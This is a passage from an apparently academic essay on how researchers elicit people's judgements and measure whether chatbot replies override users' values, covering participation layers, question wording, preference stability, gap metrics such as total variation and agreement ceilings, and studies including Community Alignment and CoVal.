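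A check for overriding also differs from a planning workshop because it produces a number that can embarrass the developer. If outside researchers publish a gap of 50 questions in 100, they give the chatbot's opponents a strong argument. A developer that keeps the figure private and announces that it "listened to 500 women" does what the critics fear. The critics' argument is strongest against checks that a developer commissions, interprets and keeps private, but it isn't evidence that asking people is generally worse than not asking them. A developer could meet much of the objection by committing in advance to publish the result and to revise the system if the gap exceeds a stated size.

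Even a check with real consequences shouldn't decide everything. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by private companies can't replace democratic institutions, particularly on matters that call for law. A panel of users can judge whether a chatbot's tone respects fathers, but lawmakers, whom citizens can vote out, should decide whether a father may marry off his 14-year-old daughter.

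### Taking part at the level of a specific use

Suresh and colleagues accept much of this criticism and propose a different place for participation. They argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far any community can shape a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other developers adapt to many uses. Participation depends on knowing who will be affected and how, and nobody can specify that for a model meant to serve nearly everyone. The companies that build these models also don't answer to any particular community.

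They therefore divide the system into three layers. The "foundation" is the general model. The "subfloor" above it is a set of shared tools, norms and governance for one field, such as reproductive health. The "surface" is a specific application, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility. Communities would have the most say at the surface, where the users and likely harms are known, and each application could build on the subfloor instead of starting from scratch. For the woman with the training course, the surface might be a careers chatbot run by an Indian women's organisation, and the subfloor might be a shared set of norms for advice that involves families.

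This proposal makes it clearer whom to ask. It works best where the organisation running the application answers to its users and can change the instructions or switch to another model. That is realistic, since four of the five CSOs that Hamna and colleagues interviewed had already deployed chatbots. If the women's organisation found that its chatbot kept telling users to ignore their families, it could act without the model developer's consent.

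But working at the surface doesn't in itself give people power. Johnson and colleagues followed this framework in their workshops, but the researchers still made the decisions. The foundation also limits what people can change at the surface. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a model fine-tuned for one purpose inherits the limits and biases of the model underneath. The women's organisation can tell its chatbot to ask about the family's reasons, but it can't undo the leaning towards independence that the model may have acquired in training.

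The approach is also hard to extend. Johnson and colleagues say that methods like theirs aren't feasible for the thousands of communities a general model serves. The subfloor is meant to spread the work, but shared norms for "family advice in India" would bring back the national average and its faults. Sloane and colleagues add that companies expect a product to spread to new places without matching increases in cost, but meaningful partnerships need money and attention in each place.

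The biggest gap concerns people who use a general chatbot directly. If the woman types her question into one, there is no women's organisation between her and the developer, and she has no way to take part. Only the developer can revise that chatbot, so the critics' demand for power over it has not been met.

### Pay and the work of mediators

Someone has to persuade people to take part and help them do it, however much say they get. In World Wide Dishes, people called community ambassadors did this work. Over 170 ambassadors and contributors took part, and their collection had reached 765 dishes from 106 countries by the end of April 2024. According to Hall, Dalal and colleagues, the ambassadors built trust, made participation possible in practice, and interpreted local customs and values for the project.

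Trust mattered because general appeals brought in few contributions. One organiser kept posting on social media with disappointing results, then began asking people individually. Another, who had run free classes in Lagos for over six years, thought people contributed because they already trusted her.

Contributors could read the consent form in their own language but still couldn't understand it, so the team wrote a shorter version and explained terms such as "cookies". Ambassadors asked for a website that would work on slow 2G phone networks, and filled in the form for contributors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who couldn't get online. They also held office hours to explain which photographs people could legally submit. Contributors wanted to talk on WhatsApp rather than by email, which brought the project into the ambassadors' private lives.

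An organiser from Egypt used her knowledge of customs to time her appeals for Ramadan, when families cook special dishes. Contributors often rang their mothers and grandmothers to ask how to make a dish. Hall, Dalal and colleagues conclude that crowdsourcing platforms should let people consult their families, though many now penalise shared answers. Consulting family suits recipes better than judgements about whether an AI overrode someone's values. If a chatbot tells a woman to ignore her mother, and she asks her mother whether it should have, her answer may not be her own.

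This evidence comes from nine organisers, all of whom had also served as ambassadors. They wrote or recorded their recollections some months after the project, and contributors' experiences are mostly reported second-hand. There was no comparison project without ambassadors, so the account is better evidence of what the work involved than of how much difference it made.

The contributors were unpaid because the organisers, who would have preferred to pay them, had no money for it. Some ambassadors became selective about whom they asked, since they were in effect asking friends and relatives to work for free. Their selectiveness also affects who ends up in the data, because an ambassador's circle is already a narrow sample and becomes narrower if she approaches only those who can spare the time.

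Researchers who did pay participants paid widely varying amounts. Johnson and colleagues gave workshop participants £75 in Britain and 500 rupees in India, then worth less than £5. Lower prices in India explain only part of the difference. Hamna and colleagues paid data workers 10 rupees for each question they wrote or adapted and 20 for each chatbot reply they evaluated, so a worker needed 25 evaluations to earn what a workshop participant in India received. Paying per item rewards speed, which is a drawback when workers need to notice that a chatbot has made a user's decision for her in a fluent, friendly reply.

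Unpaid projects have to motivate people in other ways, and this can affect their judgement. Ambassadors for World Wide Dishes encouraged contributions by showing people how poorly existing AI systems represented their cultures. This does little harm when people are contributing recipes. But someone checking whether a chatbot overrides her values may be quicker to find fault with its next reply if she has just seen several bad examples, and the gap would then grow for a reason unrelated to the chatbot's values.

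## How people are asked to judge an output

Premise 2, that researchers can elicit people's judgements faithfully, depends on how and when they ask. The same woman may give a different answer if the interviewer rewords the question, offers different replies to choose from, or comes back three days later. A different answer would change the measured gap even if the chatbot had stayed the same.

### Five questions that sound alike

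Suppose researchers show the woman with the training course three replies. Reply A tells her she is free to ignore her family. Reply B asks why they object and suggests ways to persuade them. Reply C advises her to do as they wish. She could answer five questions about the replies as follows.

| Question | Her answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which would you rather receive? | A | It cheers her up after an argument |
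| Which do you think is better, on reflection? | B | She will still be living with her family next year |
| Which fits the values common in your town? | C | Most families she knows would expect it |
| Is this reply acceptable? | Yes, for all three | None of them is rude |
| What should a good answer do? | Explain how other women managed it | None of the three does |

Studies do not always separate the first two questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive. Hamna and colleagues asked their Indian data workers "Which response do you think is better?", which sounds like a request for a considered judgment, but advised them to follow their personal preference. A woman who has just quarrelled with her mother might choose reply A under either wording, and reply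 B a day later.

Asking people "which response do you think is better?" produces an endorsement judgement. Checking for overriding requires this kind of judgement, ideally made after some reflection, because overriding concerns the user's own values. Asking "which response fits the values common in your country or group?" produces a typicality judgement, a factual claim about other people. If a developer built the chatbot on typicality judgements, it would give the woman reply C, overriding her values because she had accurately reported what other people value.

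People can also be wrong about what is typical. If most women in the town privately approve of the course, but each believes her neighbours disapprove, most will call reply C typical although few endorse it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Researchers can avoid it by asking people for their own views and counting the answers, as in the values survey that Agarwal and colleagues used to build PLURAL.

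In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested how far people's answers about themselves differ from their answers about social norms. They gave 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States seven scenarios each in which a custom clashes with a personal preference. In a typical scenario of this kind, a guest in India is expected to wait for the host to begin but would rather eat while the food is hot. Participants said what they would do themselves and what would be considered socially appropriate. Compared with what they thought appropriate, participants in Brazil and India were more willing to depart from custom, and those in the United States and South Africa were less willing.

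The differences were modest overall, which suggests that the choice between the two questions may matter less than the running example implies. But people who answer both questions about the same scenario may try to sound consistent, which would shrink the difference. The scenarios also concerned people's conduct, so a study of chatbot advice might get different results. Participants agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country, so someone who asks Indians about Indian customs should expect more disagreement than an outsider would guess.

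Asking whether something is acceptable sets a lower standard. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) draws on a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in ten situations. For a few of these, participants also said what someone who disapproved would see as the main problem, such as vulgarity or a lack of consideration. A similar follow-up question would help check for overriding because it could separate objections to a chatbot's manners from objections to its values. The rating alone would miss a good deal, since the woman may find reply A perfectly acceptable and still think that it decides her question by the wrong value.

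### From single ratings to group discussion

In the simplest format, a person rates one reply at a time. Hamna and colleagues used it with 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions for the study. The raters answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to whether each reply was clear, helpful, accurate and complete, and recorded a voice note explaining each rating. Rating replies individually can show that all of them are poor, which comparing them cannot. But raters can only score what is on the form. A reply in clear Hindi that tells the woman to ignore her family and explains how to enrol could get a "yes" on all four questions, since none of them concerns values.

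Ratings also depend on whether raters think they are being evaluated themselves. Hamna and colleagues found that the workers became much more willing to criticise once they understood that they were the evaluators. Developers who don't explain this may mistake politeness for approval.

The same workers found it quicker and easier to compare two replies than to rate one. Comparisons also avoid the problem that people interpret ratings such as "somewhat" and "yes" differently. But a developer who sees only that the woman prefers reply A to reply C will train the chatbot towards reply A, even if she dislikes both.

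Ranking four replies gives six pairwise comparisons from one reading, compared with three from picking only a favourite. The extra comparisons may be less useful, because a person who knows her favourite and least favourite may order the other two almost at random.

All these formats begin with the system's output, which may anchor people's answers. A woman who reads "you are free to ignore them" may start to see her problem as one of freedom, and then judge every reply by how much freedom it gives her. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Chan and colleagues in which people's judgements about who should receive a kidney varied with the feedback they received and its source. Examples can have a similar effect. When Hamna and colleagues showed workers a sample question about snakebite, several wrote questions about rat bites. The researchers also suspect that a sample question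 about mango and jackfruit in pregnancy partly influenced the question about papaya leaves and dengue.

One remedy is to ask people for a judgement on the case before showing them any reply. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere did this in an exploratory study for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). About 200 people in each of five countries judged prepared replies to ten prompts and could describe a better one if none suited them. For four further prompts, they wrote the reply they would want. The researchers then classified what people had written by the values it expressed. Asking people to write replies can uncover one that no model produced, but the results depend partly on the researchers' interpretation, and few people can write a good answer about, say, the law on domestic violence.

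People can also write the criteria for a good answer, as members of the public did for CoVal. Such a list would include the woman's wish to hear how others managed, which a choice among replies A, B and C would never reveal. But criteria are harder to apply than to write. "Respect the family" could favour reply B or reply C, and two women who both endorse it may not discover that they disagree until they see the replies.

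Group deliberation can reveal that disagreement. A moderator presents a case, participants give their reasons and hear other people's, and the group then tries to agree on a rule or records where it differs. Hamna and colleagues describe STELA, a project that held deliberative focus groups with underrepresented communities in the United States to work out rules for chatbots. Deliberation shows the reasons behind a judgment, which a click does not, and it may bring up facts that some participants didn't know. But it also exposes people to social pressure. A young wife may not contradict a woman of her mother-in-law's age, and the group's agreed rule would then hide her dissent. Collecting private answers before and after the discussion would show who had changed their minds, but not whether they had been persuaded or had deferred to others.

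### The Community Alignment study

Zhang and colleagues used the choice format in their main survey. They released the work in 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region.

The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom." Each participant saw 20 of them at random and picked a favourite from four short replies to each. One reply was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model. The same model also wrote replies with instructions to reflect different values, and the researchers chose three of these: one for each end of a value scale and a balanced one in between. Participants read the replies in their own languages, except that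 half of the Indian participants read them in English and half in Hindi.

For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of two that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as personal autonomy and tolerance. Choosing a secular-rational reply scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. A person's score on the first scale was the average over their choices. The second scale was scored the same way, with self-expression at 1, so each person's two scores gave a point in a square.

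People's scores varied widely within every country and clustered loosely around the balanced middle. Scores were similar across countries, which the researchers attributed to the everyday, non-political prompts. The variation within countries is another reason not to treat a country as having one set of values.

Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts in their own words. A program based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced reply that people had seen and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0. The program correctly scored 80% to 91% of the replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, depending on the language and the scale. In English, almost every model fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner of the square. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so the results describe systems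 now several generations old.

### What the 41% figure measures

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English replies align with only 41% of human preferences. It would be natural to read this as saying that people agree with the models 41% of the time, but the calculation is different. The researchers took the lowest score that the models reached on each scale, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and counted the people whose own scores, *h*₁ and *h*₂, were at least as high on both:

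coverage = share of people with *h*₁ ≥ *m*₁ and *h*₂ ≥ *m*₂.

If the lowest model scores were 0.60 and 0.55 (invented numbers), a person with scores of 0.70 and 0.90 would count as covered. A person with 0.90 and 0.50 would not, because her second score is below 0.55.

The figure therefore measures how much of the spread in people's values falls in the region where the models are. A person who scores 1 on both scales counts as covered even if no model has similar scores. A covered person may also dislike many of the models' replies. Because the models' lowest scores set the boundary, one unusual model could raise the figure considerably, and adding models could never lower it.

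The researchers also left out every choice of the default reply, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The exclusion was reasonable because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values and would have given those values two of the four places. Including these choices shifted scores towards self-expression, though many people in every country still fell on the survival side.

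But the excluded choices are also the study's best evidence of how much people like a model's normal answer. People everywhere chose the default more often than the 25% expected by chance. Nearly two-thirds of choices in India went to another reply, compared with 39% in the United States. A developer could reasonably conclude from this that the default suits Americans better than Indians, but could not conclude it from the 41% figure.

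Leaving out the default also means that each score rests on few choices. If the prompts were split equally between the two scales, a typical participant saw about seven on each, and an American who chose the default at the average rate had about three choices left to count. Someone who picked at random among the other replies would then typically score about a quarter of the scale away from the middle, so some of the variety within countries may be due to chance.

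### Choosing among replies that all say the same

A preference dataset records only choices among the replies that researchers offered. If the replies are four versions of "you are free to ignore them", the developer will not learn whether the user wanted any of the four.

Researchers usually draw the candidate replies independently from one or more models, with some randomness in how each word is chosen. Zhang and colleagues tested how often a set of four replies drawn this way lets people choose between different values. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets contained a traditional reply and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. More randomness didn't reliably widen the range of values, since a model can word the same advice in many ways.

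If each reply has the same chance *p* of being traditional, a set of four contains at least one traditional reply with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. If that probability is 0.15, *p* is about 4%, and the woman would have to read about 23 independent replies to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

Negatively correlated sampling makes a reply less likely to be added to a set of replies that already contains a similar one. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The model has the earlier replies in its context as it writes each new one, so it can avoid repeating them. The share of sets that included traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share that included survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although neither was in the instruction.

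To test whether this matters for training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM and used an automated judge to simulate a person who always prefers, for example, the more traditional reply. They trained models on these choices and compared them with the originals. Models fine-tuned on independently drawn candidates won little more than half of the comparisons, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on negatively correlated candidates from one model won roughly 70% to 90%. The same judge chose the training examples and scored the results, and no people took part. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the candidate set limits what a model can learn, but no evidence that users would like the outcome.

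Even with negatively correlated sampling, two in five sets still lacked a traditional reply. The traditional replies that the model does write may also be caricatures. If reply C has a scolding tone that no real aunt would use, most women will reject it, and the developer may wrongly conclude that they don't care what their families think.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At the start of each conversation, people chose among three negatively correlated replies and a default one. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can see how much they disagreed. People also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which would help a developer tell whether someone had rejected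 a scolding tone or the advice itself.

### Asking the same person again

The same person may answer even a well-worded question about a varied set of replies differently a week later. The best evidence on this comes from judgements about who should receive a kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose between two fictional patients who differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many dependants they had. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

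The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their more frequent choice, so the lowest possible value is 50%. In the larger of their two experiments, which kept 52 participants, stability was at least 99% on three pairs where almost everyone agreed and between 86% and 88% on three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

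These percentages overstate how consistent people are. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time gives the same answer on two separate days only about 76% of the time, because 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. People took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, and when asked to confirm a selection, they went back less than 2% of the time. They changed their choice most often when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients similar priority, which fits the idea that the choice was close.

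Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. People may be more consistent than this comparison suggests, because each model of the same person used only one session's answers, which made it less precise. Even for a simulated decision-maker who followed a fixed rule, the models' predictions matched for only 89% of pairs.

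*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers with a larger sample, analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when some differences between the patients favoured one and some favoured the other. Models trained on the least stable participants' answers made errors more often than models trained on the most stable participants' answers, by 16 percentage points with one common method. Most people who began the study did not complete three sessions, and those who dropped out may have been less consistent than those who stayed.

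There is less evidence about chatbot replies. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of replies again. They preferred the same reply in 68% of cases. Slight preferences were less reliable, so the researchers used only strong preferences to test their models. The sample was very small, and the replies differed in how they used personal information, not in cultural values. Nobody in these studies judged advice about a family, so we can only guess whether the woman would give the same answer again.

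### Whether unstable answers can guide a system

If the woman prefers reply A on Monday and reply B on Thursday, a developer who trains the chatbot on Monday's answer may be training it on a passing mood. People were almost perfectly stable on easy cases but wavered on those that divide opinion, where the check matters most. Researchers can't simply drop these close cases because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, they are also the most informative about how a person weighs one consideration against another.

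One way to handle inconsistent answers is to repeat the question and pool the answers of many people. Suppose that 80% of women usually prefer reply B, and that each woman departs from her usual answer 14% of the time. A single survey would then find 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14, or about 72%, in favour of reply B. Random variation of this kind makes a majority look smaller but doesn't reverse it. A narrow majority is still hard to interpret. In one of the kidney cases, 52.9% of answers favoured the first patient, while people departed from their usual choice almost 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues doubt that anyone can say which patient the group preferred.

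Averaging also doesn't help with a chatbot that advises one woman at a time, because the view it might override is her own. Repeating the question would show whether her view is settled, but not why she changed her mind. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied increasingly on a single feature as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired or worked out what mattered most to them. A developer should ignore changes caused by tiredness and respect a considered change of mind, but a list of choices doesn't distinguish the two.

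Another approach is to let people say they are unsure. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups of about 60 people the same 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%.

Forcing a choice changed the result. People who had to choose picked the more popular patient 83% of the time. Among people who could flip a coin instead, the figure was 89% excluding coin flips and 77% with the flips split equally between the patients. Neither figure matches the forced-choice result, so researchers can't work out afterwards who was unsure. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people may be undecided because the options seem equal, because both are bad, or because each is better in a way that is hard to trade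 against the other. The woman's reason could well be the last one, if reply A gives her the course and reply C keeps the peace at home.

Uncertainty can guide a developer. If many women are unsure, a reply that settles the question for them is risky, while one that asks what matters to them still suits them if their feelings change from day to day. Language models may need training to hesitate in this way. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offered models the same coin flip and found that they chose it much less often than people did, even when the researchers reworded the option. But an "unsure" button also lets people avoid a question that is tiring, or dangerous to answer with a relative in the room.

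The remaining option is to have people deliberate before they answer, so that the developer acts on considered views. Interviews about kidney allocation in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) give some support to this. Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their reasons, so a quick choice would have recorded opinions they soon dropped. Another four wanted more information, which they said might change their judgement.

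It is unclear whether deliberation produces stable answers, because the interviewers did not ask the same people again a month later. Someone who changes her mind once while giving reasons might do so again. Deliberation also makes participants less like the users they represent. After two hours of discussion, a group of women may agree that the chatbot should always ask why the family objects, while a woman who has not had that discussion may want a quick answer. A developer who follows the group has better reasons for the revision, but still needs to show the new reply to women who did not take part.

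## How the gap between judgements and outputs is measured

Under Premise 3, a gap between people's judgements and a system's outputs indicates overriding. Whether it does depends partly on how researchers calculate the gap. In the invented example, most women wanted a reply that gives weight to the family on 70 of 100 questions, and the chatbot gave one on 20. Subtracting these totals gives a gap of 50, but the chatbot may have gone against most women on more questions than that. The number would be 50 if all 20 replies fell among the women's 70 questions, and 90 if they all fell among the other 30.

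### Four ways to calculate a gap

The agreement rate avoids this problem because it compares people with the system one question at a time:

agreement = choices that match the system's ÷ all choices.

The system's choice is the reply it gives or, if the system scores replies, the one with the higher score.

A distance between two distributions compares how people's answers divide with how the system's outputs divide. The simplest is total variation. If *P*(*o*) is the share of people who choose response *o*, and *Q*(*o*) is the share of the system's outputs that are *o*, then

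TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*o*) − *Q*(*o*)|.

Suppose 20% of women choose reply A (ignore the family), 60% choose reply B (ask why they object) and 20% choose reply C (do as they wish), while the chatbot gives A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. The differences are 50, 40 and 10 points, and half their sum is 50 points, or 0.5. This means half of the chatbot's replies would have to change to match the women's choices.

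Total variation ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a town answers "agree", a model that always answers "strongly agree" and one that always answers "strongly disagree" are both at the maximum distance of 1. Earth mover's distance accounts for order by measuring how far along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match the town's. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of predicting national survey answers using this measure and one that ignores order, and reached the same conclusions with both.

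Mean absolute error suits systems that researchers have placed on several cultural scales. Agarwal and colleagues used it to test models trained on PLURAL. They took nine dimensions, such as deference to power and planning for the future, from GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. A model answered 100 dilemmas for each dimension, and an automated judge scored every answer from 1 to 7. If *m* is the model's mean score on a dimension and *c* is the country's score,

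MAE = (1/9) Σ |*m* − *c*|.

Because this measure compares means, a chatbot that scores 2 on half the dilemmas and 6 on the rest counts as a perfect match for a country that averages 4. A lower error also doesn't show that a model has become distinctively Indian or Japanese. Training on PLURAL reduced the error by 15.7% to 27.7% in five countries, but the five models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries.

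The last measure, correlation, shows whether people and the system put things in the same order. One version is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Rank correlation runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. It doesn't measure how far apart the chatbot's answers and the women's judgements are. If a chatbot gives the family more weight on exactly the questions where women do, but always far too little, the correlation is perfect and the chatbot may still override their values every time.

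These measures can give conflicting results. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested how well 17 models could predict the way users of Reddit communities would divide their votes among about four comments. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the real distributions but had the lowest rank correlation, at 0.009. It picked the most popular comment less than 10% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. This may be because it spread its predictions almost evenly across the comments. An even spread is seldom far from a divided vote, but it contains no information about which comments people prefer.

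Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, guard against this by comparing a model's distance with that of a perfectly even spread, *U*:

score = 100 × (1 − TV(*P*, *Q*) ÷ TV(*P*, *U*)).

A model that does no better than an even spread scores 0. The best of the 45 models tested scored 40.8, and ten scored below 0.

### The agreement ceiling

A chatbot's rate of agreement with a group means little without the agreement ceiling, which is the highest rate it could reach given how much the group's members agree with one another. If 60% of women prefer one reply and 40% prefer another, no single reply can match the preference of more than 60% of them. A chatbot that matches 58% of their choices is therefore close to the ceiling, even though 58% looks poor compared with 100%.

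*UrbanAlign* (2026) describes a system that predicts how people judge street scenes, and estimates the ceiling for its accuracy from how often human raters agree with each other. It splits the raters into two random halves, compares the majority choice in each half, and repeats this 100 times. The two halves agreed on 78.4% of pairs when judging which scene looked livelier, and on 86.7% when judging which looked more depressing. The system was right 69.4% of the time on the first question and 68.5% on the second, so its accuracy was almost the same on both, but its shortfall from the ceiling was about twice as large on the second.

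Researchers calculate the ceiling in several ways and need to choose one that fits the comparison. If a share *p* of people prefer the first of two replies, two people picked at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². With a 60–40 split, they agree 52% of the time, but a chatbot that always gives the more popular reply matches 60% of people. A system can therefore agree with individuals more often than they agree with one another. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) make this argument with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

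The mistake they describe is still common. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports and agreed with one another 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper bound and concludes that its model, at 65.7%, had come most of the way to it. But the model had more room to improve than this suggests. The three experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs and split two to one on nearly all the others, so a system that always sided with the majority would have matched about 85% of the individual judgements. That figure is somewhat too high, because with three raters chance decides some of the majorities.

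In *TASTE* (2026), five designers chose between pairs of AI-generated designs. The accuracy ceiling for each pair was the share of designers who chose the more popular design, which averaged 74.1% across pairs. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% as a warning sign, because the most likely explanation is that the test answers leaked into the training data.

People's own inconsistency also limits how closely a model can match their judgements. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of people's strong preferences, close to the 73.9% that people repeated when they judged the same replies twice.

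Researchers also cannot reuse a ceiling on human agreement from another study. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that people agreed less when the systems they were comparing were close in quality. A developer who replaces one of the replies in a check for overridden values therefore has to measure the ceiling again.

### How a good average can hide an override

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users belong to one group and 20% to another. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Researchers show 100 women from each group reply A and an open reply, which asks the user what matters to her and describes both courses of action fairly.

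In the larger group, 85 women prefer reply A and 15 prefer the open reply. In the smaller group, 20 prefer reply A and 80 prefer the open reply. Women in both groups prefer the open reply because they would not leave without their family's agreement. The chatbot always gives reply A.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the chatbot | 85% | 20% | 72% |
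| Most that any single reply could reach | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| Total variation distance | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

Agreement across all users is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 20% = 72%. The chatbot overrides the values of 80 of every 100 women in the smaller group, but it looks perfect when the developer compares it with the ceiling, because no single reply could do better. If the researchers had counted the two groups equally, the same answers would have given 52.5% agreement.

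Reporting results by group reveals the problem but doesn't fully describe it. Of every 100 users, reply A overrides the values of 16 in the smaller group and 12 in the larger one. If a developer changed the reply only for the smaller group, it would still override the values of the 12 users in the larger group.

The developer could instead have the chatbot pick its reply at random, giving reply A 72% of the time. The distance for all users would fall to zero, because the chatbot's replies would split in the same proportions as women's preferences. But a woman would get the reply she prefers only about 60% of the time, or about 37% of the time if she is in the smaller group.

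If the developer gives everyone the open reply, agreement falls to 28% and the distance rises to 0.72, the largest gap of the three designs. But this chatbot overrides nobody's values, because every woman still makes her own decision. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule. Someone has to read the replies to tell whether a gap indicates overriding. It does only if the chatbot's replies settle the question and the replies that people prefer either leave it open or settle it by a different value.

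Real data contain similar hidden disagreements. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared the rules by which different demographic groups judge content unsafe with the rules implied by a majority vote. Most groups had rules that picked out content they considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. Lin and Wei's models were also less accurate for small Reddit communities than for popular ones. This may help explain why, as Gordon, Zhou and colleagues observed in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, programs that detect abusive comments or misinformation often score well on standard measures but are unpopular in practice.

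### CoVal

CoVal, which OpenAI published in January 2026, records people's reasons in the form of criteria, whereas the measures described so far show how large a gap is but not what people objected to. Hitzig and colleagues recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. For each prompt, participants ranked four replies that a model had written from different points of view. They then rated six prepared criteria from −10 to 10, where a positive number means "do this" and a negative one means "avoid this". They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants did not see. After the researchers removed unusable entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

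A reply earns points for every criterion it satisfies:

score = Σ (mean rating × ⁴√number of raters) ÷ highest achievable score.

Because of the fourth root, a criterion's weight grows only slowly with the number of people who rate it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 contributes the same. This keeps minority views in the score, but it also lets one person's strong support count as much as moderate support from 16 people. Since some criteria conflict, a reply often cannot reach the full score.

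Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study on 140 of the prompts to test whether these scores predict what people prefer. The 982 raters were 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. They ranked three replies to each prompt: the most popular reply from the first study, a version of it rewritten to satisfy more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

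When two replies had different scores, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The researchers averaged everyone's rankings into a single crowd ranking for each prompt. The scores ordered pairs of replies the same way as this ranking 75% of the time with the full set of criteria and 76% of the time with a pruned set.

The second figure is higher because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. Suppose the scores match the crowd's order on 75% of pairs, and 70% of raters typically share the crowd's preference. The scores then match an individual's choice on 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60% of pairs. The 75% figure is relevant to a developer who wants to know what most people prefer, while the 60% figure is relevant to an individual, such as the woman with the training course.

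The scores did worse on the replies from the first study, matching the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs with the full criteria and 58% with the pruned ones. This is surprising because the participants wrote their criteria after reading those replies. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the results directly because the original replies covered a wider range of scores, but a wider range should have made the order easier to predict. The gap more likely arose because the original replies took different sides, while the later ones differed mainly in completeness and clarity, which people disagree about less. If so, the lower figures are a better guide to how well CoVal handles conflicts of value.

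It is also unclear whether people preferred the rewrites that followed the criteria. Those rewrites will usually have had the highest scores, so the 60% figure suggests that people often did. But Hitzig and colleagues report no win rate for them against the general rewrites, so readers cannot tell whether the criteria improved replies more than ordinary editing would have.

The pruned version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are meant to be compatible with one another, and a reply's score is the share it satisfies. Its ordering of replies agrees with the full version's about 90% of the time, but it loses the disagreement among participants. For the prompt about polygyny in Senegal, it drops both of the conflicting criteria about religion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants. This loss matters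 even though the two versions are nearly equally accurate, because accuracy is measured against the crowd's average ranking, and representing a minority does little to improve it.

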